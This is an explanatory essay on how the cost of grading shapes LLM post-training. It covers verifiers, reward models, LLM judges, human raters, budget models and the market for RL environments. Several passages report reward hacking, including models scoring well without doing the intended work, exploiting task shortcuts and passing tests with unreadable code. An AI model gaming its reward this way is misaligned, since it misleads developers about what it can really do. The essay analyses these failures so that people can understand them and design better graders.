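# How the price of grading shapes which AI behaviors get trained

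## How a trained model is graded, and what each grade costs

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, its developer trains it to predict the next token across a very large body of existing writing. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks. It learns to do so in post-training, the later training that shapes how it behaves and solves tasks. Much of post-training relies on grades. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

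A grader can be a short program, a second model or a person, and their prices differ widely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, puts the price of one human judgment of which answer is better at about $1 to over $10 as of 2026, and the same judgment from an AI model at under one cent. On the same budget, a developer can therefore grade far more answers to arithmetic problems, which a program checks by comparing two numbers, than answers to legal questions, which someone who knows the law has to read. If developers respond to prices as other buyers do, behavior that is expensive to grade will get less training than its value would justify. The size of this effect depends first on how many grades the training needs.

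### One round of reinforcement learning

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) splits post-training into three parts. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked examples. Preference tuning trains it to give answers that people, or a model trained on people's choices, rate as better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to score the model's answers, such as a unit test that runs code and checks the output.

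The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a model it named R1-Zero, each training step starts with 32 questions from fields such as mathematics and programming. The model writes 16 complete answers to each question, and an element of chance in the choice of tokens makes the answers differ. Each complete attempt is a rollout. A program then scores every rollout for a correct final answer and for keeping to a prescribed format. Next, the training algorithm compares each score with the others for the same question and computes what researchers call an advantage:

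advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Ignoring format, suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm updates the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, within limits on how far one update can shift the model. The updated model then answers the next 32 questions.

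The score is the only information about an answer's quality that reaches the update, so a lucky guess counts as much as a sound derivation. When all 16 answers earn the same score, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the 16 grades the developer paid for. This happens with questions that are far too easy or far too hard. Grades also go out of date quickly. DeepSeek trained on each rollout once and then generated new ones.

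Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions with 16 answers each, which required 512 grades. The full run of 10,400 steps took about 5.3 million grades, and over that run the model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A person who graded one answer a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 44 years to grade all the answers from that run. Smaller research runs still need grades by the hundred thousand. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) used 20,000 examples for each task and normally 8 rollouts per example, so one pass through a task's data took 160,000 grades. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) needs 8,192 grades for a single batch.

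### The four graders

Every grader has a fixed cost, which the developer pays once to build it, and a marginal cost, which the developer pays for each grade. The average cost of a grade is the fixed cost divided by the number of grades, plus the marginal cost. A grader that is expensive to build can therefore be cheap per grade if it produces enough grades during training before it goes out of date.

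A verifier is a program that checks an attempt by fixed rules. For mathematics, DeepSeek's program compared the final answer with a stored one, and for programming it ran the code against prepared test cases. The fixed cost is that of writing questions with known answers, or tests that catch wrong code, and there is now a market where laboratories buy such material. The marginal cost is usually that of a moment of processor time. But a verifier checks only what its rules cover. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, which no rule penalized. For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek added another cheap rule that rewarded the share of words in the target language. The reasoning became more readable, but the model performed slightly worse.

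Some verifiers require a lot of computing resources. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trains models to operate a computer, and grading each attempt requires a whole simulated machine for the model to act on. The project runs 2,000 of these machines in parallel and resets each one after every attempt. Its smaller model needed about 23,000 hours of graphics-processor time for a full run, most of it to produce the rollouts. The verifier in *JURY-RL* (2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. Early in training, verification added about 200 seconds to a step that otherwise took 100. Using a language model as judge added only about 80 seconds, but it cannot offer Lean's formal guarantee.

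To make a reward model, engineers take a language model and give it an output layer that produces one number instead of text. They train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has already picked the better one. In the standard form that Lambert sets out, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

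Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The reward model can then respond to qualities that nobody knows how to write as a rule, such as clarity or tact, but only as far as the recorded choices reflect them.

Each additional grade is cheap because the reward model processes the answer once and generates no text. The main expense is the judgments used to train it. DeepSeek trained the reward model that scored R1's helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. At Lambert's prices, that many human labels would cost from $66,000 to more than $660,000. DeepSeek instead had one of its earlier models compare each pair four times, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

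Reward models also go out of date. A reward model learns from people's judgments of one version of a language model's answers, and further training makes the language model's answers less like the ones people judged. Lambert reports that the best preference data comes from the current family of models, and cites 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. Heavy training against an outdated reward model makes reward hacking more likely, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because of reward hacking and because retraining them takes a lot of computing. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

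An LLM judge is a general language model prompted with grading instructions. Under one early prompt, which Lambert reproduces, the judge compares two answers on points such as accuracy and depth, then gives a short explanation and a verdict. The prompt also includes a warning against favoring the longer answer or the one that comes first, so its designers probably expected those errors. The fixed cost can be as small as the cost of writing the prompt, and a developer can change what the judge looks for by editing a sentence, with no new training. The fixed cost grows when experts write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one task, each marked as met or not met. The marginal cost is the price of the text that the judge reads and writes.

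A judge can assess only what it is given. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, tested LLM judges on 24 investment-banking tasks that called for spreadsheets, slides and other office files. One judging system read a log of the model's actions and never opened the files. Another read text that software had extracted from the files, which can lose the structure of a spreadsheet's formulas. Grading one attempt cost about $0.41 to $3.37, depending on the system and the model behind it, while producing the attempt cost $0.60 on average. The rubrics had about 100 criteria per task, so a verdict on one criterion cost between 0.4 and 3.3 cents, which is closer to Lambert's figures than the cost per attempt suggests.

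To get the correct verdicts, Dücker and colleagues had two practicing investment bankers judge each of the 2,464 criteria independently, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. An expert can open the files, knows the conventions of the trade, and may notice a fault that the criteria don't cover. But experts disagree with one another, and raters in general have biases. Lambert lists a preference for long answers and for answers that flatter or agree with the reader.

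Even so, he describes human labels overall as noisy with little bias, and AI labels as consistent but more biased. Buying more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce a shared bias, so a thousand cheap grades with the same error can't replace a few good ones.

Human grading has a fixed cost too. The developer has to find a supplier and agree on detailed instructions. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Teams can expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches, and they have to book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead.

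### The bill for 100,000 grades

R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps and 5.3 million grades. At $1 each, those grades would cost $5.3 million, and at one cent each, $53,000. If a verifier used a thousandth of a cent of computing per answer, they would cost $53. A hundred thousand grades, enough for about 195 steps, would cost $100,000, $1,000 and $1 at the same prices.

| What one grade covers | Price per grade, 2026 | 100,000 grades |
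|---|---|---|
| A person's choice between two answers (Lambert) | about $1 to over $10 | $100,000 to over $1 million |
| An AI model's choice between two answers (Lambert) | under $0.01 | under $1,000 |
| An LLM judge's verdict on one criterion of a banking task (Dücker and colleagues) | about $0.004 to $0.033 | $400 to $3,300 |
| An LLM judge's verdicts on a whole banking task (Dücker and colleagues) | about $0.41 to $3.37 | $41,000 to $337,000 |
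| A verifier's comparison of a short answer with a stored one | close to zero | close to zero |

These are marginal costs, and for a reward model they leave out most of the total cost. Suppose a developer spends $500,000 on human judgments and trains a reward model on them. If the reward model then gives 100,000 grades, each has cost $5 before computing, as much as asking a person. Over 5.3 million grades, the cost falls to about 9 cents each. But the reward model would have to stay accurate throughout, and DeepSeek's decision to stop after 400 steps makes that doubtful.

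The table also shows that automatic grading is not always cheaper than human grading. An LLM judge that applies a full rubric to a long piece of office work can cost as much as a person choosing quickly between two chat answers. For the same job, though, a person costs far more. If we assume that a banker earns $100 an hour and needs two minutes per criterion, grading one attempt against 104 criteria would cost about $350, roughly a hundred times as much as the most expensive LLM judge.

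### How the prices are moving

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped very fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do so for 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

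Other measurements are less dramatic. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given performance level falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the most advanced models rises 3- to 18-fold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that a quality-adjusted price index for the whole market fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But the price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use enough extra reasoning tokens to cancel out the lower price per token.

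The rate that applies to grading depends on the job. Deciding whether two short answers mean the same thing gets no harder each year, so last year's judge is still good enough, and its price should fall at roughly Epoch's rate. Judging a legal memo from a model that improves every few months may require the newest judge each time, with longer reasoning, which could erase the saving. Lambert's example of an AI judge is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so his price of under a cent is for a judge well behind the current ones.

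The price of human grading has not fallen in the same way. Lambert describes the cost of human labor as roughly constant, and it has little room to fall, because a $10 label buys six minutes from someone who earns $100 an hour, and a careful reading can't be sped up. Suppose a human grade costs a dollar and a model judge's grade costs a cent, a ratio of 100. If the human price stays the same, the ratio rises to 1,300 after one year of judge prices falling at Epoch's rate, or to about 210 at the rate of Zhu's index. But if the judge has to keep up with the model it grades, and its price per task has stopped falling, as Zhu found, the ratio stays at 100.

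## An economic model of why training effort follows cheap grades

The best-known argument that training follows cheap grades is AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it. He expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to check.

Wei gives five conditions that make a task easy to check: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a developer can check many at once, the result closely follows the solution's real quality, and the result ranks solutions by degree instead of only passing or failing them. Speed and scale determine what a grade costs, and the other three conditions determine what it is worth. Wei adds that a developer can make a task easier to check by writing an answer key or test cases in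 advance, which adds a fixed cost but lowers the marginal cost of each grade.

His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to check. But he notes that a benchmark without cheap, reliable checks would struggle to become popular, so the list of solved benchmarks would look much the same if the law were false.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar case in *Verifiability*. He says that to practice a task, an AI must be able to start over, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Otherwise, it has to learn the skill through imitation or from training on something else. He thinks this explains why models are so uneven, with rapid progress in mathematics and code and slower progress in creative and strategic work.

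How easy a task is to check also depends on the model attempting it, so a task can become trainable without any change in the grader. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which models had to reproduce an experiment. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded pass-or-fail, but models had been meeting more of the 14 requirements for the code since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning, because the attempts were all too poor for a checker to tell apart.

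Karpathy (2026) adds a second influence on what models do well, the laboratory's attention. His rough formula multiplies ease of checking by that attention, the available data and the economic value of the task. It appears in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which a language model drafted from his talk and he then checked. His example is chess, where GPT-4 may have improved on its predecessor largely because OpenAI added more chess data. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing".

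Verifier's law conflates how a laboratory divides its money among tasks with how training divides a model's effort among the qualities of a single answer, such as whether code passes its tests and whether it is readable. A laboratory could spend heavily on legal work and still reward only the part of a legal answer that is easy to check.

### How a laboratory divides its budget

Take a laboratory that values two tasks equally. A grade costs $0.01 on one task and $1 on the other. If n grades produce an improvement of R(n), the laboratory wants to maximize

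R(cheap grades) + R(expensive grades)

subject to

$0.01 × cheap grades + $1 × expensive grades = budget

A laboratory splits its grading budget best when the last dollar spent on each task buys the same improvement, because otherwise it could gain by moving a dollar from one task to another. Since a cheap grade costs a hundredth as much as an expensive one, the laboratory should keep buying cheap grades until another one adds only a hundredth as much improvement as another expensive grade would. How many cheap grades that takes depends on how fast returns diminish.

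With square-root returns, twice the improvement takes four times as many grades, and the value of one more grade falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of grades bought. If cheap grades cost a hundredth as much as expensive ones, the laboratory keeps buying them until the next one is worth only a hundredth as much as the next expensive one. That takes 10,000 times as many cheap grades as expensive ones, so the laboratory spends 100 times as much on cheap grades in total.

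With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the number of grades adds the same improvement, so the value of one more grade is inversely proportional to the number already bought. The laboratory then splits its money evenly between cheap and expensive grades, so it buys 100 times as many cheap ones.

With returns of −1/n, performance approaches a ceiling, and the remaining gap halves each time the number of grades doubles. One more grade is worth 1/n², so the laboratory buys only ten times as many cheap grades as expensive ones, and the expensive task gets ten times as much money as the cheap one.

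| Returns on n grades | Spending on the cheap task | Spending on the expensive task | Cheap grades | Expensive grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √n | $99,010 | $990 | 9.9 million | 990 |
| log n | $50,000 | $50,000 | 5 million | 50,000 |
| −1/n | $9,091 | $90,909 | 909,000 | 91,000 |

The table divides a budget of $100,000. The cheap task gets more grades in every row, so anyone who counts grades will see a shift toward cheap tasks whatever the returns, but either task can get more of the money. The effect of a further fall in the price of cheap grades also depends on the returns. If that price drops 13-fold, the yearly rate that Roodman and Bye found for AI in general, the square-root spending split widens from 100 to 1 to 1,300 to 1 in favor of the cheap task. The logarithmic split stays the same, and the −1/n split widens from 10 to 1 to about 36 to 1 in favor of the expensive task.

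Which row is closest to real training? Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to find out how returns behave, mostly on mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

gain = largest possible gain ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^B)

The midpoint is the amount of computing needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half. If computing stands in for the number of grades and B is 1, the late part of this curve has the same shape as −1/n.

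The early part of the curve gives very different results. Suppose 100,000 grades would take either task halfway to its ceiling. The laboratory should then spend its first $9,000 entirely on the cheap task, which brings that task to 90% of its possible gain. With a budget of $20,000 the best split is even, and with $1 million about $900,000 goes to the expensive task. On this curve, exclusive attention to cheap tasks is best only when the budget is small.

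Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found something between the logarithmic and −1/n cases. They trained a Qwen model with 8,192 graded answers per step, fitted both a logarithmic and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps, and could barely tell the two fits apart. When they continued to step 350, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while a run that mixed in code bent toward a ceiling. Neither result supports the square-root case, the only one of the three in which spending shifts toward the cheap task.

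I would still not rule the drift out, for a simple reason.

A laboratory that has exhausted one cheap task can move on to another. With 50 cheap tasks and one expensive task, it would spend five-sixths of its money on the cheap ones even if returns follow −1/n. Both studies trained only on tasks with automatic checks, so returns on tasks that people grade may follow a different curve.

Skewing a training budget toward behaviors that are cheap to grade is efficient if it yields more improvement per dollar. It becomes a distortion if that improvement is worth more or less to the laboratory than to society, or if the grade mismeasures the goal.

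Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) note in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that economic theory expects private and social value to agree when markets are perfectly competitive and people can trade everything they care about, including effects on third parties. AI training falls well short of these conditions. A false medical answer can harm someone who never paid for the model, and a customer who can't recognize a careful answer won't pay extra for one.

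Suppose the expensive task is worth four times as much to society as to the laboratory. With square-root returns, the laboratory still spends 100 times as much on the cheap task as on the expensive one, while the best ratio for society is about 6 to 1. Most of the skew is therefore a distortion, although the efficient budget still favors the cheap task. The size of a corrective subsidy would depend on the gap between the expensive task's value to society and its value to the laboratory.

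Mismeasurement distorts training effort even when private and social value agree. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding models, describes every check as a proxy for what people intended and argues that training widens the gap between the two. When scores rise on a task that is cheap to grade, the laboratory therefore overestimates the value of the last dollar it spent on that task. This error should be largest on the tasks the laboratory trains most heavily.

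### Why a weaker incentive can work better

The same problem arises within a single answer, and economists have studied it in human jobs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who can measure only some parts of a job. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

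Whether the critics are right depends on how the activities interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the standard definitions: activities are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. For a teacher with limited hours, test preparation and creative work are probably substitutes. If tests measure basic skills perfectly and nothing measures higher-order thinking, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus rate reduces to

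bonus rate = value of basic skills − (value of higher-order thinking × displacement)

Displacement is the effort on higher-order thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 per unit and displacement is 0.6, the best bonus rate is 0.4. If displacement is 1, the best rate is zero and the employer should pay a fixed wage. If the activities are complements, displacement is negative, and the employer should pay a larger bonus than basic skills alone would justify. When the test is noisy, the best rate usually moves closer to zero, because a bonus makes the teacher's pay depend partly on luck.

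In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2018) explains why cutting the bonus helps. At the full rate, the teacher works on basic skills until the last bit of effort is worth only as much as the burden it puts on the teacher. The employer loses almost nothing if the teacher drops that last bit, and the freed time goes to neglected work that is still worth more than the burden of doing it.

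A fixed wage works in this theory because people do some work without a bonus and are willing to follow directions about how to divide their time. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who can measure a contractor's speed but not the contractor's care. If effort on speed and effort on care are perfect substitutes, any bonus for finishing on time leads the contractor to put all effort into speed. If a careless job is worthless, the homeowner does better by paying no bonus.

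Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the argument to AI by treating a reward function as an incomplete contract. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but finds it hard to reward the car for making room for other drivers. The designer may therefore need to reward speed less strongly than the measurements would allow, and sometimes should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

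*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when a designer keeps optimizing an incomplete reward. In its example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention caps the sum of their squares at 100. The best outcome sets each to 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only ad revenue and engagement quality ends with those at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. More generally, the paper proves that if such optimization settles at a final state, every unrewarded attribute ends at its minimum.

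The comparison with human work has a limit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a person paid only to move boxes will still walk around a vase, because law, custom and conscience fill the gaps in the contract. To fill those gaps, a language model has only what it learned in pretraining and earlier post-training, and further training can erode that. A laboratory weakens an incentive by making the reward smaller or training on it for fewer steps, as DeepSeek did when it used preference rewards only briefly for R1.

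### Wang and Huang's model of a trained AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the multitask argument into a model of AI training. Their five axioms are that an answer has several qualities, that the evaluation covers fewer qualities than matter, that the AI's behavior responds to the evaluation, that the AI has finite resources, and that useful combinations of tools create new qualities to evaluate.

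A language model has no effort to withhold in the way a teacher does, but it has a limited amount of computing for each answer. Wang and Huang assume that it divides this budget as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities. Each quality has a true weight w, which is its value to the developer, and a measured quality also has a reward weight r. A number between 0 and 1, lambda (λ), sets how far the reward drives behavior, as opposed to the developer's full goal, which the AI may have partly absorbed. The effective weights are

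measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Consider a coding model whose developer values passing tests and readability equally, with a true weight of 1 each. The reward covers only the tests, with a weight of 1, and lambda is 0.8. The effective weight is then 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 for passing tests and 0.2 for readability. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it, the model behaves as if it were maximizing

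√(effort on tests) + 0.2 × √(effort on readability)

At the maximum, readability gets 0.2² = 0.04 times as much effort as tests, so a budget of 1 splits into about 0.96 for tests and 0.04 for readability. The developer receives a value of √0.96 + √0.04, or about 1.18. An even split would give √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, so the developer loses 17% of the possible value because of the missing reward.

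Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than the developer would want, and that total value always falls short of the best possible. The proof is sound, but the result follows mostly from the effective weights, which put unmeasured qualities at a disadvantage from the start.

They also divide each effective weight by the true weight to get a distortion index, which a developer could estimate before releasing a model. In the coding example, the index is 1 for tests and 0.2 for readability. Because all effort comes from one budget, an index is meaningful only in comparison with the others. Wang and Huang instead state that a measured quality gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. But in the example, tests have an index of exactly 1, and their share of effort still rises from 50% to 96%. If the reward weight falls to 0.9,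 the index drops to 0.92, and tests still get about 95% of the effort.

Because the budget is fixed, shrinking the reward for passing tests toward zero returns the split to 50 to 50 and gives the developer the full 1.41. Taken literally, the model implies that developers should not reward tests at all. Real laboratories train on tests because doing so makes an AI better at programming. Wang and Huang's equations leave out that gain because they describe only how training divides a given amount of ability.

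In their result on tools, each tool brings at least one quality to evaluate, such as whether the AI used it correctly, and each pair of tools that interact brings at least one more. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who can afford five checks per tool covers up to 91% of the qualities with 10 tools, but at most 10% with 100. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, coverage eventually approaches zero. Coverage falls more slowly when fewer pairs interact. If only a tenth do, five checks per tool could still cover 84% of the minimum number of qualities at 100 tools. The count also gives every quality equal weight, whereas a developer would check the most valuable ones first.

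One grader could judge the whole result without a separate check for each quality. Wang and Huang reject this because a single score gives the AI only one dimension of feedback. In their own equations, though, an AI that maximizes a single score splits its effort in the best possible way if the score adds up every quality at its true weight. Over thousands of attempts, an AI can learn many things from one score, provided that the score changes when any of the qualities changes. The difficulty is the cost of a grader that can detect all of those changes.

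### What lambda and spillovers do to the result

The loss depends heavily on lambda. In the coding example, a lambda of 0.5 gives an 80 to 20 split and a value of 1.34, only 5% below the best. At 0.2, the loss is under 1%, and a developer would gain almost nothing by paying to grade readability. At 0.8, grading readability would recover the whole 17% loss. Teaching the model the full goal and grading more qualities are therefore substitutes here, although Wang and Huang call them complements.

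Nobody can measure lambda directly. Wang and Huang propose to estimate it by comparing a model's behavior with and without evaluation, but habits learned in training can persist when no one is grading. A model that has learned to write unreadable code to pass its tests may also write it when it isn't being tested. The comparison would then find no difference and suggest a lambda near zero, even though the reward had completely shaped the behavior. Lambda may also differ between qualities, since a model could have learned to value readable code but not admitting doubt.

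The equations also leave out spillovers, in which training on one quality improves or damages another. Wang and Huang accept that an unmeasured quality can benefit from effort on a related one, but say that this reduces the distortion without removing it. In some cases, though, a spillover can remove it. If half of the effort on passing tests also counts toward readability, perhaps because well-organized code is easier to get right, the best split puts all the effort into tests. The model with a lambda of 0.8 does this, so the developer gets the highest possible value, about 1.71, without grading readability.

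Spillovers also change how the laboratory divides its budget. When an expensive grade costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, the break-even spillover is one-hundredth, meaning that 100 cheap grades improve the expensive task as much as one expensive grade does. At that point the laboratory has no reason to buy expensive grades, because a dollar of cheap grades buys the same progress on the expensive task and improves the cheap task as well. If the spillover is harmful, as when mathematics training weakens a model's habit of declining questions it can't answer, each cheap grade does damage that its price doesn't include.

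Cheng and colleagues found both positive and negative spillovers from training. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks, one model got better while the other got worse. On a puzzle called BoxNet, Qwen's first-try success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell.

The proposed explanation is that training changes which strategies a model tends to use. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in Qwen's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Performance improves on tasks that call for the strategies that worked in mathematics and declines on tasks that need other strategies. The result depends on the original model as well as the training data, so a laboratory has to grade each new model on the neglected task to find out whether a spillover seen in an earlier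 model appears again. Grading 1,000 answers at $1 each would cost $1,000, far less than training on that task, and would show whether the cheap training had helped or harmed performance on it.

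## What laboratories buy in the market for training tasks

AI laboratories build some of their graders and buy others from outside companies, usually as part of a whole training task. A task consists of a prompt, a setting in which the model acts, and a grader that scores the result. The setting, which the industry calls an RL (reinforcement learning) environment, might be a copy of a software project with a bug to fix, or an imitation booking website where the model has to find the cheapest room. These purchases are the most direct public evidence of which behaviors laboratories pay to train.

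Most contracts are secret, so much of what outsiders know comes from interviews. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at task sellers, large laboratories and smaller, newer ones for Epoch AI, and published the results in January 2026. Several interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Especially complex programming tasks could cost $20,000, but rarely did.

The setting can cost far more than a single task. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put a simple replica of a website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. But one replica can serve hundreds of tasks, and laboratories keep it for later models. If sold separately and used for 300 tasks,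 the simple website replica adds about $67 to the cost of each task and the Slack replica adds $1,000.

Prices also depend on whether the buyer gets exclusive use of the task. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, so a task that sells to several laboratories for $400 each would cost $1,600 to $2,000 exclusively. That premium makes sense if the seller expects four or five customers for an ordinary task. Exclusivity gives the buyer a head start on its rivals, but when every laboratory insists on it, the industry pays several times to build similar graders.

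### What a "free" check costs per attempt

The price of a task adds to the cost of a verifier's grades, which people often call free. Suppose a laboratory makes 64 attempts at a task each time it uses the task in training, and uses it five times across research runs and final runs. A task priced at $200 to $2,000 then costs $0.63 to $6.25 for each of the 320 attempts. Lambert's price for a human judgment was $1 to over $10.

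| Price of the task | One use, 64 attempts | Five uses, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $3.13 | $0.63 |
| $2,000 | $31.25 | $6.25 |
| $20,000 | $312.50 | $62.50 |

The cost of each grade depends as much on how many times a laboratory can use a task as on the task's price. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, since a model learns nothing from a task it never solves. One of them said a laboratory might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A fast-improving model therefore uses up its tasks sooner, which raises the cost of each grade.

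The comparison with a human label makes the program look too expensive, for two reasons. The price of a task covers the prompt and the setting as well as the grader, and a human grader would need those too. Lambert's figure is also for a quick choice between two answers, whereas grading one banking task would take about $350 of a banker's time. A program that can do the same job for $6.25 is much cheaper than the banker.

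Most of the money laboratories spend on training tasks pays for people's time. Brendan Foody, who runs the task seller Mercor, gives an example in Sequoia Capital's 2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. If a task takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, Mercor spends $1,500 before adding any profit.

The time spent building a task goes into making its instruction, setting and grader fit together. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project that trains models to operate a computer, writes tasks automatically because writing them by hand is expensive. At a minimum, each grader must give 0 to the setting as the model first finds it and 1 to a correctly finished version. A grader can meet this condition and still fail to match the instruction, for example by accepting only the one solution its author had in mind. The project therefore has a second stage that tests and repairs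 each grader independently.

Sellers also have to check their tasks for shortcuts that a model could exploit. In a programming task, for instance, a model may find the fix by reading a later version of the project. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. Mercor has a model attempt each task ten times, scores the attempts, and uses software and human reviewers to check that the scores match the task's goal.

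Coding tasks cost less than tasks in other fields partly because programmers already write tests for their own projects and often publish them. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, was built from 450,000 proposed changes to open-source projects. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program then kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass without breaking any others. About 21,000 tasks remained, fewer than 5%, but nobody had to write their tests from scratch. Legal memos have no comparable source of ready-made checks, since lawyers don't publish a program that checks each memo.

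A laboratory that buys a good verifier also gets consistent grading. The same result earns the same score on every attempt, and flattering or confident wording has no effect on a program that only inspects a file or a database. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) measured how well such programs work on two sets of tasks in simulated software. The researchers planted missing or wrong work in the model's runs, and the programs rejected 252 of the 261 altered runs. But six runs with an unwanted duplicate passed the same tests as correct ones. Three published training methods compute their reward from those tests alone, so each would give those runs full marks and would not discourage the extra action.

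### Mechanize's argument that cheap tasks waste compute

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a laboratory may have reason to pay $2,000 for a task when it could buy one for $50 or $100, because the task is a small part of the cost of training on it. They work at Mechanize, which sells programming tasks to laboratories, so they gain if laboratories believe them.

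They start from the price of computing. The model Grok 4 cost its users $15 per million tokens of output in August 2025, and its owner could have sold the computing it used for training at that price. They expected one attempt at a task to take 500,000 tokens within a year, which would cost $7.50. With 64 attempts per use, one use of the task would cost $480, and five uses would cost $2,400. At the 100,000 tokens per attempt that were typical when they wrote, five uses cost $480, so they conclude that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient.

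They then argue that tasks and computing are complements, so a shortage of one wastes the other. Whether this justifies buying expensive tasks depends on how much the laboratory spends on computing for each task. Suppose half of all $100 tasks are good enough to teach the model something, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks. If the laboratory spends $2,400 on computing per task, each useful task costs it $5,000 in total when it buys the $100 tasks and about $3,800 when it buys the $1,000 ones. If it spends only $240 on computing per task, the $100 tasks are the cheaper choice, at $680 per useful task compared with about $1,400.

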